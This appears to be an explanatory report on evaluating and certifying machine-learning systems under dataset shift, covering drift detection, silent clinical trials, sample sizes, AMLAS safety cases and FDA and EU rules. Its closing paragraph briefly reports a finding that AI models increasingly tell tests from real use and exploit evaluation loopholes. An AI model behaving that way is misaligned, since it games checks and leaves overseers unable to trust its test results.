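Priye and colleagues tested a system that sorts requests to a virtual assistant by purpose, with a precision target of 0.90, under dataset shift. When out-of-scope requests, which match none of its categories, rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 0.753 under the old threshold. Reweighting the calibration cases with the true new proportions raised precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With proportions estimated from unlabelled data, it answered 68.7%, but precision reached only 0.867.

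Reweighting cannot help when the inputs stay the same and the right answers change. Researchers simulated this by turning a share of the confident correct answers into errors. When they changed 5% of these answers, recalibrating on fresh labels brought precision back to 0.913, with about half of requests answered. When they changed 10%, no threshold could be certified in any run.

In one test, a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic had an 11.3% rate of detecting a change affecting 2.5% of answers within 2,000 probes. Small samples make such changes hard for any monitor to detect. Labelling 5% of 2,000 requests gives 100 labels, and a 2.5-point rise in the error rate adds two or three errors to them, which could easily happen by chance.

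### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

Many companies monitor the inputs instead, because this requires no labels. Drift detectors compare recent inputs with those from an earlier period and flag differences. Lee ran three standard detectors on the supply-chain records, and all three reported a shift in all eight tasks. One detector trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The classifier succeeded more than 99.9% of the time on every task, including the sales office, where coverage fell by 0.1 points. Across tasks, the detectors' readings correlated at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage.

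Shift detectors can also miss a loss of accuracy. Common networks did clearly worse on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, although a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of images. Detectors measure how much the inputs have changed, but the loss of accuracy depends on whether the model uses the inputs that changed and whether those inputs still have the same relationship to the label.

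An alarm also leaves the cause open. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the data pipeline, the software that gathers and prepares a model's inputs. Their example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 subscribers are inactive and 60% of them will leave, compared with 5% of the active ones. One month the records show 550 inactive subscribers. There are two possible explanations:

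- People have lost interest. If the newly inactive behave like the old ones, about 350 subscribers will leave, and the model's predictions are still good.
- The software has failed to match half of the subscribers with their listening records and filled in zeros. Only about 105 will leave, and the model wrongly gives 450 active people a 60% risk.

Activity figures are identical whether subscribers have lost interest or the software has failed to match their records. Lost interest may call for retraining the model, but a failed match calls for repairing the software. Retraining on the faulty records would teach the model that inactive subscribers mostly stay.

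Estimates of accuracy can be wrong in the same way. Reweighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old labelled one and assumes that the label stayed the same while the recorded values changed, as happens in a pipeline fault. Leest and colleagues simulated each cause and measured how far each method's estimate was from the true F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

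| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records not matched | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true and did worse than assuming no change when it was false. Leest and colleagues propose using the pipeline's logs to identify which faults occurred, then reproducing those faults in old labelled data. They reweight that data to match the new population and score the model on it. This generally improved the estimates in their simulations, but it covers only the faults that the logs record.

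### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on live cases, but staff do not see its predictions. The predictions therefore cannot influence treatment, which would affect the outcomes used to judge the model. Unlike a test on stored records, a silent trial also exposes the model to the live data pipeline.

*The silent trial* describes testing a model that predicts whether infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction, without using its predictions in patients' care. The model's AUROC had been 0.90 in development and was 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages and the side of the affected kidney were distributed differently, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

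Smaller losses seem common. *DEPLOYR* reports that 12 models for predicting laboratory results generally had AUROCs several percentage points lower in a silent trial than on past records, possibly because some data fields in the hospital's archive were not available when the models made their predictions.

A silent trial has to run long enough to collect useful labels. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions and grouped results by month. With about 175 admissions a month, a monthly accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about six points, so a three-point drop from one month to the next could easily be chance.

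The number of cases needed depends on the question. The first three rows below follow from the usual formula for sampling error. The others come from Priye and colleagues, who count the cases needed for an 80% chance of passing.

| What the owner wants to know | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, if near 90%, to within 3 points | About 385 |
| Accuracy, if near 90%, to within 2 points | About 865 |
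| Sensitivity, if near 80%, to within 8 points, when 5% of patients have the condition | About 1,920, of whom 96 have it |
| That precision is at least 90%, when it is really 95% | 179 answered cases |
| The same for each of 50 subgroups at once | 450 answered cases per subgroup |
| The same for 50 subgroups, when precision is really 91% | 13,407 answered cases per subgroup |

A few hundred local labels are enough to catch a large failure, such as the one in the kidney model. Certifying that every subgroup meets a target is impractical if the model only just meets it.

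These counts are valid only if the labelled cases are a random sample, which hospital records often are not. Doctors order blood tests for the patients they are worried about, so the outcome is unknown for everyone else. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines this problem in intensive-care data, using a model that was trained at one hospital and predicts abnormal blood results at others. It concludes that correcting only for differences between the hospitals' patients, or only for selective testing, can give a wrong estimate of how well the model performs in use. A hospital can avoid part of the problem by choosing some patients at random and checking their outcomes.

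## What a test score can support in an assurance claim

An assurance claim is a statement, backed by evidence and argument, that a system will perform acceptably in stated conditions. "The model is 99% accurate" names no conditions. Suppose the model looks for fractures in wrist X-rays, and the figure comes from a held-out test of 10,000 images. That test supports a longer sentence:

> Version 3.1 of the model agreed with a panel of two radiologists on 99.0% of 10,000 wrist X-rays (95% interval 98.8% to 99.2%). The images were a random sample of the wrist X-rays that two hospitals' emergency departments took of adults during 2024, after staff had removed blurred ones.

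| Part of the claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Version 3.1 | Whether the next version, or a copy trained from another seed, errs on the same images |
| Agreed with two radiologists | Whether the radiologists were right |
| 99.0% of images | How the errors divide between missed fractures and false alarms |
| Adults at two hospitals | Children, and every other hospital |
| During 2024 | The effect of next year's scanner |
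| After staff removed blurred images | How many patients would get no answer |

Overall accuracy can hide the most important errors. If 200 of the 10,000 images show a fracture, a model that makes 100 errors could be missing half of all fractures. The claim should give sensitivity and specificity separately, each with its own interval. For a sensitivity of 90% measured on 200 fractures, the interval is about ±4 points, compared with ±0.2 for overall accuracy.

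The interval also assumes that the images are independent. If the test set has four images of each patient and the model gets all four right or all four wrong, there are only 2,500 independent cases, and the interval for accuracy doubles to ±0.4 points.

A hospital wants to know something else, namely whether the model will miss few enough fractures among its own patients next year. To get from the test to that claim, it needs several more premises:

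1. Its patients and images resemble those in the test, or differ only in the proportions of groups that the test covered.
2. Its doctors would label the same images in the same way.
3. Staff will use the answers as the developers assumed.
4. Nothing important will change, or someone will notice if it does.
5. The remaining errors are tolerable, given the harm that each kind does.

For validation studies, Riley and colleagues distinguish reproducibility (performance in a population and setting like those used in development) from transportability (performance in an intended setting that differs from them). A held-out test from the original source is evidence only of reproducibility, so it gives little support to the first premise when the hospital is new.

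### Cases unlike anything in the test

Suppose a model has a 1% error rate on the test, and 5% of the cases it meets in use are unlike anything tested. If the other 95% behave like the test cases and $e$ is the unknown error rate on the unfamiliar ones, then

$$\text{field error}=0.95\times 0.01+0.05\,e$$

Since $e$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the field error can be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%, and the test cannot narrow that range.

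Cutting the test error tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the worst-case error only from 5.95% to about 5.1%, while halving the share of unfamiliar cases lowers it to about 3.5%. Developers who want a stronger claim will therefore often gain more from collecting data on the missing conditions, or from making the system pass such cases to a person, than from raising the test score. One of the objectives for autonomous systems set by SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, is that they tolerate operational inputs inconsistent with their training inputs.

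### Claims about rare failures

Some claims need a very low failure rate. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent case, the chance that it handles $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5% for a system that only just misses the target:

$$(1-0.0001)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 29{,}960$$

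To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 representative cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,400 cases in total to support the same claim.

A good system can easily fail this test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 cases is only about 22%. Even at 1 in 100,000, it is about 74%. Priye and colleagues call the chance of obtaining a certificate its availability, and recommend calculating it before collecting the data. They also require the developer to finalize the model, its thresholds and the subgroups before drawing the sample. A developer who repairs the model after a failure and reruns it on the same cases loses the guarantee.

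How representative the test cases are matters as much as how many there are. Suppose the system passes 30,000 test cases without a failure, but one field case in 1,000 is unlike any of them. By the earlier calculation, its failure rate in the field could be as high as 11 in 10,000. The claim holds only if such cases are rarer than the target rate, or if the system handles them safely.

### The AMLAS argument

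Industries such as nuclear power, rail and defence use safety cases to set out premises like these. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a particular context. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York, adapts the method to machine learning (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). An AMLAS argument is a tree with a safety claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the ends of the branches. The tree also records assumptions and context alongside the claims that depend on them.

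*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a detector that finds stop signs in a driverless car's camera images.

1. **Scope.** The team decides what the component must do in this car and environment. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
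2. **Requirements.** The team turns these needs into measures that suit a model. Mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and misplaced boxes, must be at least 0.90. It must stay there across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.
3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example uses German images for a car that will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs not found on British roads. It also adds synthetic images because too few show heavy rain.
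4. **Learning.** Developers train many candidates, score them on an internal test set and choose one that meets the requirements.
5. **Verification.** The chosen model faces data that the developers had no part in collecting.
6. **Deployment.** The team checks the model on the car's own hardware, records its assumptions about conditions of use and sets up monitoring.

Test accuracy supports two claims in this tree, one in the fourth stage and one in the fifth. Dataset shift mostly undermines the claims around those two.

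| Claim | Evidence | Effect of dataset shift |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets the requirements on the internal test | Test score | None, since the claim covers only those images |
| The model meets the requirements on the verification data | Test score | None, for the same reason |
| The data are relevant to the conditions of use | Comparison of data with the environment | British roads may differ from German ones in more than their signs |
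| The test data are sufficient for the operating context | Written justification | A condition that nobody listed appears |
| The test platform represents the real one | Comparison of hardware and software | A new camera alters the images |
| Someone will manage any broken assumption | Monitoring plan | The change goes unnoticed |

A higher score strengthens only the first two rows. If the German images are a poor guide to British roads, raising mean average precision on them from 0.90 to 0.95 does not strengthen the third row.

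Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light, so the verification score does not predict accuracy on the road. In their illustration, the detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5 on an artificial scale, so the argument holds if fog in normal operation stays below that level. Data chosen this way show under which conditions the model fails, but estimating how often it will fail requires a second, random sample from the conditions of use.

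Completeness takes many samples even for one kind of sign. The six listed features have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, and the example requires samples of every viable one.

Even without dataset shift, a safety need can be translated into the wrong model score. Suppose testers pool the frames from all stop signs and the detector finds a sign in 95% of them. If the misses are scattered, the car has many more chances to see each sign and will almost always stop. If ivy covers one sign in 20 and the detector misses that sign in every frame, the pooled score is the same, but the car fails to stop at one junction in 20.

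Other teams have used AMLAS. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. Paterson and colleagues also describe a prostate cancer system already in clinical use, whose deployment revealed a hazard the original analysis had missed. The system correctly classified tissue as cancerous but marked too little of that tissue on the map it gave doctors. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to define precise safety measures for a model, how to justify the required properties of the data, and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid. AMLAS makes explicit the premises that a test score leaves out, but a team can complete all six stages and still be wrong about one of those premises.

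### Certifying a narrow system like an engineered part

Engineers certify a bolt for a stated load and temperature range, and anyone may then use it within those limits. Supporters of certifying narrow AI systems this way can point to their bounded tasks, requirements that someone can write down and, as Drexler argued, components that developers can test separately and reuse. They can also cite the MASAI breast-screening trial as a practical example, since it tested a fixed version of a program within a defined screening procedure.

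The main objection is that good results at the tested points do not ensure good results between them. Engineers can infer that a bolt that holds at 10 and 20 kilonewtons will hold at 15 because they understand how steel behaves. They have no comparable basis for inferring that a network that is right about two images will be right about one that seems to lie between them. Listing the conditions of use does not help if the network relies on a scanner setting that nobody thought to list.

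Supporters can answer that a certificate can cover only the scanner models, patient groups and image quality for which the evidence is good, and require the system to refuse other inputs. This is a reasonable basis for certification where the limits can be checked automatically. It is weaker for a limit such as "patients similar to those in the trial", which no device can measure directly.

Regulators have started with modest uses of machine learning. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning, which covers applications that assist a human.

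### Certifying locally and repeatedly

The clinical evidence supports the stricter view that each site must test the system itself and keep testing it. Epic's revised sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals, so a certificate from one hospital would not have helped another set its threshold.

The strongest argument against requiring a full study at every site is the burden it would impose. A small clinic may never see enough patients with a rare disease to estimate sensitivity, and the requirement could keep a useful system from the places with the fewest specialists. Testing at other sites also provides some evidence. Riley and colleagues write that the more external validations confirm good performance in different populations and settings, the more likely a model is to be useful in untested ones.

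A short local check can supplement a large central study. For example, if the central study found 95% accuracy, each clinic could label 100 random cases and raise an alarm if the model gets more than ten wrong.

| True accuracy at the clinic | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 80% | 99% |

The check detects a large drop in accuracy but often misses a moderate one. To detect a fall from 95% to 90%, a clinic must label several hundred cases or pool its results with those of similar clinics.

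Renewal also matters for a new version of the software. The 30,000 failure-free cases in the earlier calculation apply only to one version. Its maker can reuse them for the next version only by arguing that the change could not have affected the relevant behaviour. That argument would have failed for Waymo's August 2025 software release.

### Very high reliability

Testing alone is impractical for supporting the strictest claims. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that claim by testing would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous operation. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about conventional software in 1993. For learned models, it is also hard to show that the test hours represent future ones.

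Designers reply that no single component has to support the whole claim. Suppose a car has two ways to detect a stop sign, such as a camera and a map, and each fails on 1 in 100 signs. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 10,000. Supporting each component's rate takes about 300 test cases without a failure, so 600 cases seem enough to support a combined rate that would take 30,000 to test directly.

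The claim now needs evidence that the camera and the map fail independently. If the map is also wrong for one in ten of the signs that the camera misses, perhaps because both problems occur at recently rebuilt junctions, the joint failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Two neural networks trained on similar images are a poor choice for the pair, because Recht and colleagues found that such networks share many mistakes.

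A mathematical proof that small changes to an image will not alter the network's answer can extend testing a little. Paterson and colleagues note that current methods cannot handle networks as large as those in many industrial products, and the proof covers only the images examined. When a system must be very reliable, most of the support for the claim therefore has to come from the surrounding design: independent safeguards, limits on what the component controls, and a safe response when it fails.

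### American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI systems that count as medical devices. Its firmest advice on changing them is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued on 18 August 2025. A manufacturer can include a change plan in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The plan has three parts:

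- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact.

Brown and Szewczyk write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that some modifications still require a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

Such a plan fits the case for renewed certification, because the regulator approves the retesting method before anyone knows the results. But it covers changes the manufacturer makes to the model. If the patients or scanners change and the model does not, the plan alone may not reveal a drop in accuracy.

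The FDA has so far only asked for comment on how to measure that kind of decline. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) sought evidence on monitoring methods until 1 December 2025, and the agency stressed that the document was not draft or final guidance. The request notes that many AI-enabled devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

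The FDA's broader advice on managing an AI-enabled device throughout its life, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), has been a draft since January 2025. The agency placed it on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI.

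Generative AI medical devices may need a different kind of test. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 describes testing every possible input to such a device as impractical. It explores an approach modelled on how doctors are trained and credentialed. Developers would first run broad benchmarks of knowledge and safety, then confirm performance in real or clinically representative conditions. They could do this with tests on past patient data, a silent trial or a randomised trial. The paper does not commit the FDA to this approach. Under it, a benchmark score would be only the first stage of the evidence, even for open-ended devices.

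### European rules and the International AI Safety Report

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its main requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions. Article 10 requires data that take account of the geographical and functional setting in which the system will be used, which resembles the relevance claim in AMLAS. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after sale. The Act sets no general accuracy threshold, so a provider must still justify its figure.

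These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. For high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

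The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The review covers general-purpose AI, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to a system built for one task. A wrist-fracture detector, for example, cannot recognise a test, but its test score can still mislead because next year's X-rays differ from last year's.
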